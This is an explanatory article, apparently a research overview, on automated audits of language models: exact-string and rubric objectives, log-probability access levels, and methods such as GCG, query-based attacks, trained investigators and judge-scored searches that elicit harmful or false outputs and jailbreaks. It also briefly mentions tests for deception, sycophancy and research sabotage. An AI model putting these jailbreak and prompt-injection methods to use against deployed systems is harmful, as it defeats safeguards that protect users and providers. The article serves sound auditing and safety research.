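# Log-probability access and judge-only scoring in automated audits of language models

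## What are exact-string and rubric objectives?

In an automated audit of a language model, an auditor picks a behaviour, such as repeating a common falsehood or going along with a harmful request, and a second language model writes inputs meant to elicit it from the first. People have found plenty of strange behaviour by writing inputs themselves, but a language model accepts practically any text, and people can read only a tiny fraction of its possible answers. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write such inputs and defined two kinds of goal for them.

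One harmless example in Li and colleagues' paper uses a question from TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions. The question is why matadors wave red capes, and the wrong answer is that the colour red angers bulls, when in fact the cape's movement does. The trained model received the question and the wrong answer, and had to write a prompt that would lead Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to support the falsehood. It wrote a question about the sights and sounds that matadors use to provoke the bull, without mentioning red. Llama's reply listed a red and yellow cape, with the explanation that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to charge. Another model then scored how far this reply supported the false claim.

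An investigator model writes the prompt, a target model answers it, and a judge model scores the answer. These names vary between papers. Li and colleagues call the judge a verifier. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, replaces the investigator with an "auditor" that holds whole conversations with the target, involving simulated users and tools, instead of writing a single prompt as Li and colleagues' investigator does. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses "investigator agent" more broadly, for a system that chooses among auditing tools to uncover a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model and that the model denies when asked.

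### From tokens to the probability of a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, a loop that also appears in Stanford University's lecture slides on language models. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities, so one prompt can give many different answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which gives the same answer each time.

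To produce a particular sentence $y$ of $L$ tokens, the target has to pick each of its tokens in turn, with the earlier ones already in place. The probability of the sentence is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Suppose a sentence has four tokens, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 (invented numbers). The product is 0.036, so the sentence should open about one answer in 28. Such products shrink fast. Forty tokens at 0.8 each already come to roughly one in 7,500.

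For that reason people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the four-token example, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities are −0.11, −0.69, −0.22 and −2.30, which sum to about −3.32. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and lower values mean less likely text. The individual terms also show which tokens make the string unlikely. Here, the last token accounts for more than two thirds of the total. The sum covers all answers that begin with $y$. An auditor who wants $y$ alone has to add the log-probability of the token that ends the answer.

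Anyone who runs the target can do this without having it generate the sentence. They join the prompt and the sentence, feed both in, and read off the probability of each token of the sentence at its position. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses this calculation on two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to measure how much each sentence of a prompt contributed to an output.

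### The exact-string objective

An exact-string objective fixes the text $y$ in advance and asks for the prompt that makes it most likely:

$$\arg\max_x \; p_m(y \mid x)$$

with $p_m$ for the target's probabilities. Li and colleagues do not solve this afresh for each string. They train one investigator, $p_\theta$, which takes a string and writes a prompt for it, and they reward it with the average log-probability that the target gives to the strings after seeing the prompts:

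$$\text{reward}_{\text{string}} = \mathbb{E}_{y,\; x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid y)}\left[\log p_m(y \mid x)\right]$$

In the bull example, $y$ could be the sentence "Matadors wave red capes because bulls are angered by the color red." A prompt that raises the probability of this sentence from one in a billion to one in a million scores better, even though an auditor who sampled a few hundred answers would almost certainly not see the sentence in either case.

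The exact-string objective measures only the probability of the original wording. If the target writes that red enrages the animal, it states the same falsehood, but the score doesn't reflect that. The same weakness appears in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, where log-probability drops sharply when a model rephrases an idea.

There is also a cheap way to win, which is to ask the target to repeat the sentence. Some of Li and colleagues' investigators learned to do mostly that. They treat repetition as a valid strategy that nobody needs to discover a thousand times, so their full objective has two more terms:

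$$\text{reward}_{\text{string}} + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m)$$

The first added term, an entropy, rewards variety among the prompts. The second penalises prompts that the target gives a low probability, which in practice means gibberish. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much variety and fluency count relative to raw success.

Li and colleagues applied the string objective to 574 threatening or abusive sentences and counted a success when greedy decoding returned the sentence exactly. They also applied it to 50 harmful requests, where the goal was compliance. Compliance has no fixed wording, so they used the opening words of a compliant answer as the string. Because a model can produce those words without anything harmful after them, the investigator's reward also included a judge's check on whether the answer was harmful.

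### The rubric objective

A rubric describes a behaviour without specifying the exact words the model must produce. *Toward a public science of model behavior*, an essay from the research lab Transluce, recommends writing the description as objectively as possible and then giving it to another AI system, which checks transcripts for the behaviour.

Li and colleagues write a rubric as a question $R$ with a wanted answer $a$. In the bullfighting case $R$ is whether the response supports the claim that matadors wave red capes because red angers bulls, and $a$ is "Yes". The investigator sees both and writes a prompt $x$. The target's greedy answer to $x$ is $y$. The reward is the log-probability that the judge, $p_v$, gives to the wanted answer after reading the question and the response:

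$$\text{reward}_{\text{rubric}} = \mathbb{E}_{(R,a),\; x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid R,a)}\left[\log p_v(a \mid R, y)\right]$$

(The formula as printed in the paper has the target's symbol where the text has the judge's. In these experiments both were Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct.)

The rubric reward also uses a log-probability, but it comes from the judge, which the auditor chooses and can run on her own machines. The reward needs only the answer from the target. However, Li and colleagues keep the fluency term from the exact-string objective, and they define that term using the target's probability for the prompt. Presumably any decent language model could replace the target there, since the term only measures whether the prompt reads like natural text.

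The two objectives are closer relatives than they look. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if an answer meets the rubric and 0 if it does not. The probability that the target shows the behaviour on prompt $x$, its propensity, is

$$\sum_y p_m(y \mid x)\, s(y)$$

An exact string is the special case in which only one $y$ counts, so the sum reduces to $p_m(y \mid x)$. With an ordinary rubric, too many answers count to list, so auditors draw samples instead. Anthropic's Bloom, a tool for testing one chosen behaviour in depth, reports an "elicitation rate", the share of runs in which the behaviour scores at least 7 out of 10. Li and colleagues take a shortcut by generating a single greedy answer, choosing the most likely next token at each step. This misses a behaviour that appears in only one of fifty sampled answers.

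A rubric can cover a broader range of outputs than an exact string, but people can disagree about whether an output satisfies a rubric, which they can't do with an exact string. Llama's answer about the cape, for example, mentioned both colour and movement, and the cape was partly yellow, so it is debatable whether the answer supports the claim that red angers bulls. Li and colleagues present it as an elicited hallucination, which seems fair, but a strict reader could call it half a hallucination at most.

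But most of the things auditors worry about have no fixed wording. Li and colleagues built 3,600 rubrics from misconceptions and 3,804 from descriptions in a psychiatric manual, such as intrusive thoughts that the speaker tries to suppress. Petri relies entirely on descriptions. Researchers write instructions in plain language, and a judge scores the finished conversations on scales such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic tried it on 14 frontier models with 111 instructions, using only a public API, the interface through which paying customers send prompts. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute has since made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has now handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit.

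### What an auditor can reach

Whether an auditor can compute these scores depends on what the target's owner lets her send and read. In the table, $y$ is the sentence about bulls.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she learns about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts and read answers | Whether it turned up in the answers she drew |
| Prefilling | Write the first words of the answer and let the target continue | How the target goes on after "Matadors wave red capes because" |
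| Log-probabilities of generated tokens | Read a number for each token the target picked, sometimes with a few runners-up | Its probability, if the target happens to generate it |
| String scoring | Supply any text and read its log-probability | Its probability after any prompt, generated or not |
| Weights | Read activations (the values inside the network) and gradients, and change the model | All of the above, plus how small changes to the input's internal representation would raise or lower its probability |

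The rows are not strictly ordered by amount of access. Prefilling gives control over the text but returns no numbers, and an owner can offer it with or without log-probabilities. It is one of the standard actions available to Petri's auditor.

For exact strings, it matters a great deal whether an interface can score a given string or only returns log-probabilities for the tokens the model generates. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) compared models from two companies. For Google's LaMDA and PaLM models, the researchers could send a short list of candidate tokens and get back the log-probability of each. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no such function, so the researchers had to add a large bonus to the candidates' logits to force them into the output. When an interface does return alternatives to the chosen token, it may list only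 the top five or so, as *Diff Mining* (2026) points out, and the log-probabilities of all other tokens stay hidden. Access to complete logits is even rarer, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reported no known commercial model whose interface returned them.

These levels are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but people use the terms loosely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and studying outputs, white-box access as access to weights, activations and gradients with the freedom to fine-tune, and grey-box access as anything limited in between. It places sampling probabilities in the grey-box category, which it describes as covering many degrees of access. Many people, however, say "white-box" when they mean only that they can see logits. Even a careful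 taxonomy can be ambiguous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists logits under grey-box access and "full access" to logits under white-box access. *Diff Mining*, which compares a model's next-token scores before and after fine-tuning, classes its simplest method as grey-box because the method reads only those scores.

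The meaning of "grey-box" has also drifted. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigating incidents after the fact, uses it to mean having a deployed system's logs, system prompts and tool records without the model's weights. That definition does not involve token probabilities. For audits of the kind Li and colleagues run, the useful sense is narrower and means black-box access plus some numbers from the model, such as log-probabilities. Even this sense doesn't specify whether an auditor can score a text of her own choosing, which is what she most needs to know.

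The choice of objective only partly determines what access an auditor needs. An exact-string objective is about the log-probability the target assigns to a string, while a rubric objective is about text that anyone with an account can collect. Even so, auditors without inside access can sometimes pursue exact strings, and log-probabilities can be useful to auditors who only have rubrics in mind.

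## How does a search for an exact string work, and what must the target reveal?

Checking only whether a target produces an exact string gives "no" for almost every prompt, so a search needs a score that improves gradually. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) used the log-probability of the wanted text as that score. They searched for prompts that GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, would complete in a specified way, such as with the name of a US senator. One prompt they found was "Florida governor", which GPT-2 completed with Rick Scott, a former Florida governor who had become a senator.

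The log-probability changes with every edit to the prompt, so an auditor can tell a near miss from an attempt that is far off. A high enough value also guarantees a match. If the target gives the whole string a probability above one half, every token in it has a probability above one half, because the string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and none of those exceeds one. Each token is therefore the most probable one at its position, and greedy decoding returns the string. Jones and colleagues often got matches at much lower probabilities, since a token only has to be more probable than each alternative at its position.

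### Searching with gradients

The best-known search of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It minimises a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p_m(y \mid x)$$

The loss is the exact-string objective with its sign reversed, so a low loss means a likely string. GCG starts from an arbitrary 20-token prompt and swaps one token at a time.

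There are too many possible swaps to test them all. Llama 2, the Meta model that Zou and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 20 positions allow about 640,000 single swaps at every step. One gradient calculation gives a rough estimate of how each swap would change the loss. GCG uses these estimates to draw up a shortlist, computes the true loss for 512 candidates from it, and keeps the best. Over 500 steps, it computes the loss 256,000 times for a single string.

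Only the estimates require the target's weights. A gradient describes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent the input inside the target. Software computes it by working backwards from the loss through every layer of the network, using the weights and all the intermediate values. An API that returns text, even with log-probabilities, provides neither, so an auditor cannot compute the gradient from its output.

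Zou and colleagues tested GCG on their own benchmark, AdvBench, which contains the threatening and abusive sentences that Li and colleagues later used. GCG produced exact matches for 88 of the benchmark's first 100 strings with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and for 57 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an older method that differs mainly in considering only one position per step, produced exact matches for 25 and 3.

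People have since written more than 30 successors, and AI agents now write them too. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library of these methods and had them devise better ones, with the same kind of loss and the same white-box access. One task was to force a model to output ten random tokens using a 15-token prompt. A known easy solution was to ask the model to repeat the tokens, but only GPT-5.5, of the agents tested, found it.

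That result fits with these prompts in general, which mostly read as gibberish. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) traces this to the loss, which has no term for fluency. GCG accepts a swap if it makes $y$ more likely, even if it breaks the grammar. Only a tiny fraction of 20-token sequences are readable sentences, so a search that ignores readability will almost never find one.

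Gibberish is a problem for an attacker because it's easy to detect. A provider can compute a prompt's perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable, and refuse anything above a threshold. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's Gemini models, considers such a filter and notes that it may also reject code, web addresses and mathematics. For an auditor, the problem is that a string of fragments that makes a model threaten someone is evidence that the model can be made to do so, but gives little information about which ordinary conversations might have the same result.

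### Keeping the score without the gradient

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates and then chooses among them by their true loss, so the gradient is easier to replace than the loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction that takes less computation. The prediction can be imprecise because the attack still checks the shortlisted candidates against the true loss. The attack still requires access to the target's internals, since the predictor reads values from inside the target.

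In an earlier paper, *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) searched without any access to the target's internals. They used an open model, Mistral 7B, to shortlist candidates and queried OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct only for the true loss. They computed that loss through an interface that OpenAI has since restricted. With a budget of 20 cents per string, they got exact matches for 86% of the 574 AdvBench strings.

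They also tried random swaps on Vicuna 7B, with no gradient and no helper model. Combined with a better way of choosing which position to change, random swaps were about 30% more efficient than the original GCG, measured in evaluations of the target's loss. Adding gradients made the improved method about twice as efficient as the original. The search therefore worked without gradients, and adding them made it modestly faster.

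The version without gradients needs grey-box access in the sense used here, because it depends on the log-probability of a text that the auditor chooses. Hayase and colleagues call it "fully black-box", but they acknowledge this dependence and leave attacks without log-probabilities to future work.

Much of their success came from the starting prompt, which consisted of copies of the wanted string. For 28% of the strings, this prompt worked before any search. When they started from random tokens, they succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings. Success also fell steeply once a string was too long to fit into the 20-token prompt. They retried 39 long strings that had failed, this time with 40-token prompts, and all 39 succeeded.

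Readable prompts were much harder to find this way. Hayase and colleagues adapted AutoDAN, a search designed to produce natural-looking prompts, to the same strings and loss. It matched one string out of 574 in one mode and none in the other, although by default it also made far fewer queries than their own method in the same setting.

### Training a model to write the prompts

All of these methods start over with each new string, but the investigator that Li and colleagues train does not have to. Its training has three stages.

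The first stage exploits the fact that it's easy to get an answer from a prompt and hard to guess a prompt from an answer. Li and colleagues took prompts that already existed, had the target answer each one greedily, and then reversed the pairs. The investigator received the answer $y$ and learned to write the prompt $x$ that had led to it:

$$\max_{p_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log p_\theta(x \mid y)\right]$$

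The probability here comes from the investigator, so this stage needs only ordinary answers from the target, which any customer can collect. For the AdvBench experiments, the prompts were 110,163 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Li and colleagues first removed near-duplicates, because a small number of users had contributed many similar messages.

After this stage, the investigator writes prompts on the right subject, but they seldom produce the exact string. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes a way to generate such candidate prompts without querying the target. The method fixes the answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order, to write the prompt that comes before it.

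The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for training a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The investigator writes several prompts for the same string. For each pair of them, Li and colleagues look up the probability that the target gives the string after each prompt. The prompt with the higher probability is the winner, $x^w$, and the other the loser, $x^l$. Let $g(x)$ be the change in the investigator's log-probability for a prompt since the start of the round:

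$$g(x) = \log p_\theta(x \mid y) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the investigator from before the round. The training then maximises the average, over all pairs, of

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(x^w) - g(x^l)\,]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the investigator to the frozen copy. The expression grows as the investigator's probability of writing the winner, relative to the loser, rises above the frozen copy's. The improved investigator then writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

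The target's probabilities $p_m$ only determine which prompt counts as the winner, and they don't appear in these formulas. The method needs no gradients from the target because training changes only the investigator's weights and treats the result of that comparison as a fixed label.

The verdict requires string scoring. If the string is too unlikely under both prompts to appear in samples, an auditor who has only samples can't tell which prompt is better. Log-probabilities of generated tokens don't help either, because the target hasn't generated the string. The size of the difference doesn't matter at this stage, so a prompt that wins by 1% gets the same label as one that wins by a factor of a thousand.

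### Penalising strategies already found

Left to itself, DPO tends to settle on the repetition trick. The third stage therefore runs DPO several times with a changed reward, following an optimisation method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. In round $i$ the reward for a prompt is

$$r_i(x, y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p^{(i-1)}_\theta(x \mid y)$$

where $p^{(i-1)}_\theta$ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. A prompt that those investigators would readily have written loses reward, and an unfamiliar one gains.

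In an invented example with $\lambda = 0.5$, a request to repeat the string gives the string a log-probability of −1, and the earlier investigators give the request a log-probability of −10, so the reward is −1 + 5 = 4. A roundabout prompt gives the string a log-probability of only −4, but the earlier investigators would hardly ever have written that prompt and give it −60. Its reward is −4 + 30 = 26, which is higher even though the prompt is worse at producing the string.

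One of the strings in Li and colleagues' web-text experiment was an encyclopedia-style passage about the red panda. The first-round investigator wrote a prompt that contained most of the passage. The second-round prompt led up to the passage with a sort of fact sheet listing names, size and weight, and the third-round prompt led up to it with a report of a new study on the animal. An auditor learns more from the second and third prompts because they are closer to text that a model might be given in ordinary use.

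The penalty uses only the investigators' own probabilities, so this stage asks nothing of the target beyond the string scoring of the second.

The extra rounds also bring the training closer to the full objective, which weights variety by $\beta_1$ and fluency by $\beta_2$. Plain DPO forces the two weights to be equal, but the extra rounds allow variety to count for more, with $\lambda = \beta_1 - \beta_2$.

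If both weights are 1, the terms for success and fluency add up to the logarithm of $p_m(x)\,p_m(y \mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, this product is proportional to $p_m(x \mid y)$, the probability that the text before $y$ was $x$. With the entropy term included, the objective is highest when the investigator writes each prompt with this probability, so that its output is a fair sample of the ways the string could naturally come about. In the web-text experiment, Li and colleagues instead set $\beta_1$ to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ to 0.1, which makes success count ten times as much as fluency.

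As written, the fluency term would also require the target's probability for the prompt. In practice, DPO keeps prompts fluent enough by holding the investigator close to its own earlier copy, which already writes fairly natural text, so no training step has to look up that probability.

Once trained, the investigator writes 25 prompts for each string. Li and colleagues rank these by the log-probability the target gives the string after each prompt, and put forward the best. An auditor without log-probabilities could still look for a match by sending all 25 prompts to the target and checking whether any greedy answer is the string. Ranking helps most when no answer matches, because it shows which prompt came closest.

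The procedure needs far fewer scorings per string than GCG. In the web-text experiment, scoring 25,000 strings with five prompts each over four rounds took 500,000 scorings. GCG needs about half that number for one string. The first stage also requires a million greedy answers, which are slower to produce than scores, but after that each new string takes 25 scorings.

### How often the strings came out

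With Llama-3.1 8B as the target, the investigator from the DPO stage got an exact match for 98.8% of the 574 AdvBench strings, using the best of 25 prompts for each. It also succeeded on all 50 harmful requests. For these, the string was only the opening of a compliant answer, and a judge based on GPT-4 decided whether the attack had worked. Li and colleagues note that this judge produces some false positives, and another table in their paper gives the result as 98%, which is one request fewer. They also tried their prompts on other models, with much less success on closed ones.

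They set these results beside GCG's 57% and 56% but warn that the figures aren't directly comparable, since Zou and colleagues attacked Llama 2 and used a different part of the data. The prompt lengths also differed. GCG's prompts had 20 tokens and the investigator's could have up to 128, while AdvBench strings run to as many as 44. Hayase and colleagues' success rate dropped sharply when a string didn't fit into the prompt, so some of the gap may exist because the investigator had more room to copy the string.

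On these strings, the investigator seems to have learned mostly to copy the target into its prompt. Li and colleagues print one winning prompt from each of the four rounds, and all four contain the complete target string with an instruction to repeat it. The result shows that Llama will repeat an ugly sentence if the request is suitably worded, which is much less alarming than Llama producing the sentence without being given it. An investigator with 1 billion parameters, an eighth of the size, also reached 100% on the strings, but only 84% on the requests.

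Still, the right wording wasn't obvious. After the first stage alone, the investigator succeeded on 2.6% of the strings. The second stage raised this to 98.8%, but string scoring may not explain the whole rise, because that stage also gave the investigator its first practice on threatening sentences. Llama had generated 5,000 of these from examples in the test set. The 98.8% therefore applies to a kind of text that the investigator had trained for, and some of the practice sentences may have been close to the test ones. An experiment that gave the investigator the same practice without the target's log-probabilities would show how much the scores contributed.

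### Success against variety

The web-text experiment is a better test of the extra rounds. Li and colleagues took 64-token passages from web pages, had the base version of Llama-3.1 8B continue them, and asked the investigators for prompts that would lead to the continuations. They tested on 4,096 such strings. The table's two score columns give log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better, and higher entropy means more varied prompts.

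| Investigator | Average score | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (plain DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Plain DPO has the best average score but by far the least variety, less than half that of the first-stage investigator. The penalty in round 2 makes the prompts the most varied of all, but also worse at their task than before any DPO. Rounds 3 and 4 recover most of the lost score and give up some of the variety. Li and colleagues found little benefit in continuing much further.

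Plain DPO is the better choice if the auditor can try only one prompt, but the combined investigator does better if she can try several and keep the best, because one approach may work on a string where another fails. The combined investigator had no such advantage on the AdvBench strings, where it succeeded on 97.7%, slightly below plain DPO. Repetition worked on nearly all of those strings, so other approaches could add little.

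Entropy can also overstate how much an auditor has learned. It measures how unpredictable the wording is, so many paraphrases of one trick can score as high as several different tricks. On the AdvBench strings, entropy rose from 0.107 with plain DPO to 3.416 with the combined investigator, but the printed examples are all differently worded requests for repetition.

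## How can a search run on samples and a judge alone?

When the objective is a rubric, the investigator writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The search repeats this cycle, and each score affects what the investigator writes next. Some systems use the score to train the investigator's weights. In others, the investigator reads its earlier attempts and their scores before it tries again. The search needs only text from the target, so it works on any model that accepts prompts.

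The judge's score often carries little information because, unlike a string's log-probability, it reflects only the answers that the target gave. If the behaviour appears once in a thousand answers, nearly every prompt scores zero, so the failed prompts can't be ranked by how close they came to producing it.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that several recent investigators use, shows how much this costs. The investigator writes a group of prompts for one goal, and each prompt gets an "advantage" that compares its reward $r$ with the rest of the group:

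$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one prompt in eight succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.65, and the seven failures get −0.38 each. If all eight fail, there is nothing to compare. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, set the advantage to zero in such cases, so the group teaches the investigator nothing. With one success per thousand answers, that happens to more than 99% of groups of eight.

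### Partial credit

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained small open models to get harmful answers from GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model. Their judge, another copy of GPT-4.1, scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on how far it addresses the goal, how harmful it is and how much detail it contains. An off-topic answer scores 0, but an on-topic answer scores above 0 if it is either harmful or detailed, so two failed attempts can get different scores. Transluce has also trained investigators against closed models using only a judge's score.

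If the target refuses every time, a graded score of its responses varies no more than a yes-or-no verdict. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore have the judge also score the prompts on whether they pursue the goal, follow the assigned strategy and make sense. The investigator can learn from this score before any prompt succeeds. However, the score reflects only the judge's view of a good prompt, since it doesn't depend on the target.

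Another remedy is to start with an easier task. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their investigators to write single messages, then trained the resulting models to hold conversations. Li and colleagues similarly trained their investigator on ordinary prompts and answers before giving it any difficult goals.

An investigator can also work on several targets at once. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe RL-Hammer, a 2025 method that trains models to write prompt injections (instructions planted in text that another model will read) using combined rewards from more than one target. With two targets, a prompt that works only on the weaker one then scores higher than a prompt that works on neither. However, the investigator may learn tricks that work only on weak models. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRed*, warn that investigators trained against weak models tend to do badly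 on robust ones, and Bullwinkel and colleagues got more effective prompts by training against a fairly strong target.

### A rubric method that needed string scoring

Li and colleagues' rubric reward uses only the target's answers and the judge's score, but they maximised it with a method that was not black-box. The method splits the task into finding an answer that satisfies the rubric and finding a prompt that leads to that answer.

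For the first stage, Li and colleagues trained a model to write answers from rubrics. They collected the target's answers to existing prompts, had GPT-4o mini write a question about each answer, and had the judge reply to the question. The model learned to reconstruct the original answer from the question and the judge's reply. They then improved it with DPO, using the judge's score to choose the preferred answers. Given the bullfighting rubric, such a model might write a paragraph about bulls hating the color red.

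The second stage treats this paragraph as an exact string and searches for a prompt that makes the target likely to produce it, with the same procedure that Li and colleagues used for threatening sentences and web text. This search requires access to the log-probability that the target assigns to the string.

Splitting the search into two stages gives each stage a score that can improve gradually. In the first, the judge reads candidate answers directly, whether or not the target would ever write them. In the second, the target's log-probability guides the search. The target doesn't have to reproduce the paragraph, because a prompt that makes one paragraph about angry bulls more likely will probably do the same for others, and any of them can satisfy the rubric.

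Li and colleagues also tried using DPO to train the investigator directly on the judge's score alone. They tested this on rubrics made from ordinary chatbot answers. The table gives the average log-probability that the judge assigned to the wanted answer, with the corresponding probability beside it.

| Source of the prompts | Judge's score | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator before DPO | −1.13 | 0.32 |
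| One-stage DPO, judge's score only | −1.13 | 0.32 |
| Two-stage DPO, with string scoring | −0.70 | 0.50 |
| Original prompts behind the answers | −0.77 | 0.46 |

One-stage training left the score unchanged, while two-stage training beat even the original prompts. Li and colleagues called the one-stage version "significantly worse" and dropped it after these early experiments. They report one number per method, without error bars or repeated runs.

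Rare behaviour doesn't seem to explain this failure, because the rubrics came from answers the target had given and the judge's log-probability was already a graded score. Competing prompts may have led to answers with nearly equal scores, so that DPO learned from labels that were mostly noise. Li and colleagues did not test this.

The two-stage method elicited 85.2% of the hallucinations and 80.7% of the aberrant behaviours from a psychiatric manual. A rubric counted as met if the judge accepted the answer to at least one of 25 prompts. Pooling the prompts from three rounds of training, 75 per rubric, raised the hallucination figure to 93%.

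String scoring contributed only a small part of these figures. Before DPO, when the investigator had learned only from the target's ordinary answers, it already succeeded on 81.7% of the hallucinations and 75.5% of the aberrant behaviours. Later training added 3.5 and 5.2 percentage points, respectively.

But counting only the best of 25 prompts can hide an improvement, because even if each prompt had an independent 7% chance of success, an auditor would succeed on about 84% of rubrics. The judge's average score shows a larger gain for the aberrant behaviours, from a probability of about 0.29 to 0.45. For hallucinations, it rose only from about 0.05 to 0.07. String scoring improved a typical prompt, but an auditor with 25 tries would have done nearly as well without it.

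### Taking the numbers from the judge

Yuan and colleagues adapted Adversarial Reasoning, a 2025 method in which one model writes and refines a plan for attacking another, to work without the target's log-probabilities. The original method scores a plan by how likely the target is to begin its answer with certain compliant words, which requires log-probabilities. Yuan and colleagues replaced this score with a graded score from the judge, which the auditor runs herself.

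The judge is an open-weight classifier that outputs "Yes" if an answer fulfils a harmful request and "No" if it doesn't. The search tries to lower the log-probability of "No". Suppose the judge assigns "No" a probability of 99% for one prompt's answer and 80% for another's (invented numbers). Both answers get the verdict "No", but the search can use the log-probability to rank the second prompt higher.

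But the judge's log-probability depends on the text of the target's answer, so two prompts that draw the same refusal get the same score. The target's own log-probability can show that a new prompt has made compliance more likely, even if the target still refuses. Like Li and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues take only the target's greedy answer, so both groups can miss behaviour that the target shows only occasionally.

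On Llama-2 7B, the original Adversarial Reasoning succeeded on 60% of requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The judge-scored version succeeded on about 50%, based on the margins Yuan and colleagues report. It also ran for fewer iterations, so the change in scoring method may not account for the full ten-point difference.

AgenticRed more than made up the difference with a better search, in which GPT-5 writes whole attack programs that can query the target and the judge. GPT-5 writes three programs per generation, tests each on 16 requests and evaluates the best on 50. Within six generations, it had produced a program that succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama-2 7B. When Yuan and colleagues removed the judge-scored method from the starting examples, progress stopped after the second generation. The programs could still call the judge, so GPT-5 had lost only a worked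 example of how to use the judge's score.

These success rates allow many tries per request. When Yuan and colleagues ran the best program developed on Llama-2 7B against seven other models, it averaged about 324 queries per success. A program developed on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, needed about 49, but it succeeded less often.

### Goals without a ready-made judge

AgenticRed could use an existing classifier because many people study harmful requests. For less common goals, such as getting a model to recommend software packages that don't exist, an auditor may have no suitable judge. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to turn a short description of the goal into a rubric, specific examples, and suggested ways to disguise the request. A smaller investigator, Qwen3-8B, receives the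 goal with an example and a disguise, and writes a prompt. A judge then applies the rubric to the target's answer.

The reward is 1 for a successful prompt, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for output from which the software can't extract a prompt. Near misses get no credit, but the investigator could learn without it because the detailed instructions made success fairly common from the start. On the training goals, Qwen3-8B succeeded with 33.89% of its prompts before GRPO training and 85% after.

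On goals the investigator had not trained for, the same training raised success only from 20.87% to 29.35%. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8%. The drop from 85% has at least two causes, since the goals were new and success was measured differently. Padmakumar and colleagues scored the new goals with the detectors in garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. These detectors mostly look for fixed patterns in the text, so they can miss an answer that a judge with a rubric would accept, or accept one that the judge would reject.

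For some of the new goals, every investigator scored zero. The large model had changed the details of the goal so much that the investigator pursued one behaviour while the detector checked for another. An auditor who uses model-written rubrics has to read them before trusting a low score. An investigator can also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

### Eliciting behaviour over several turns

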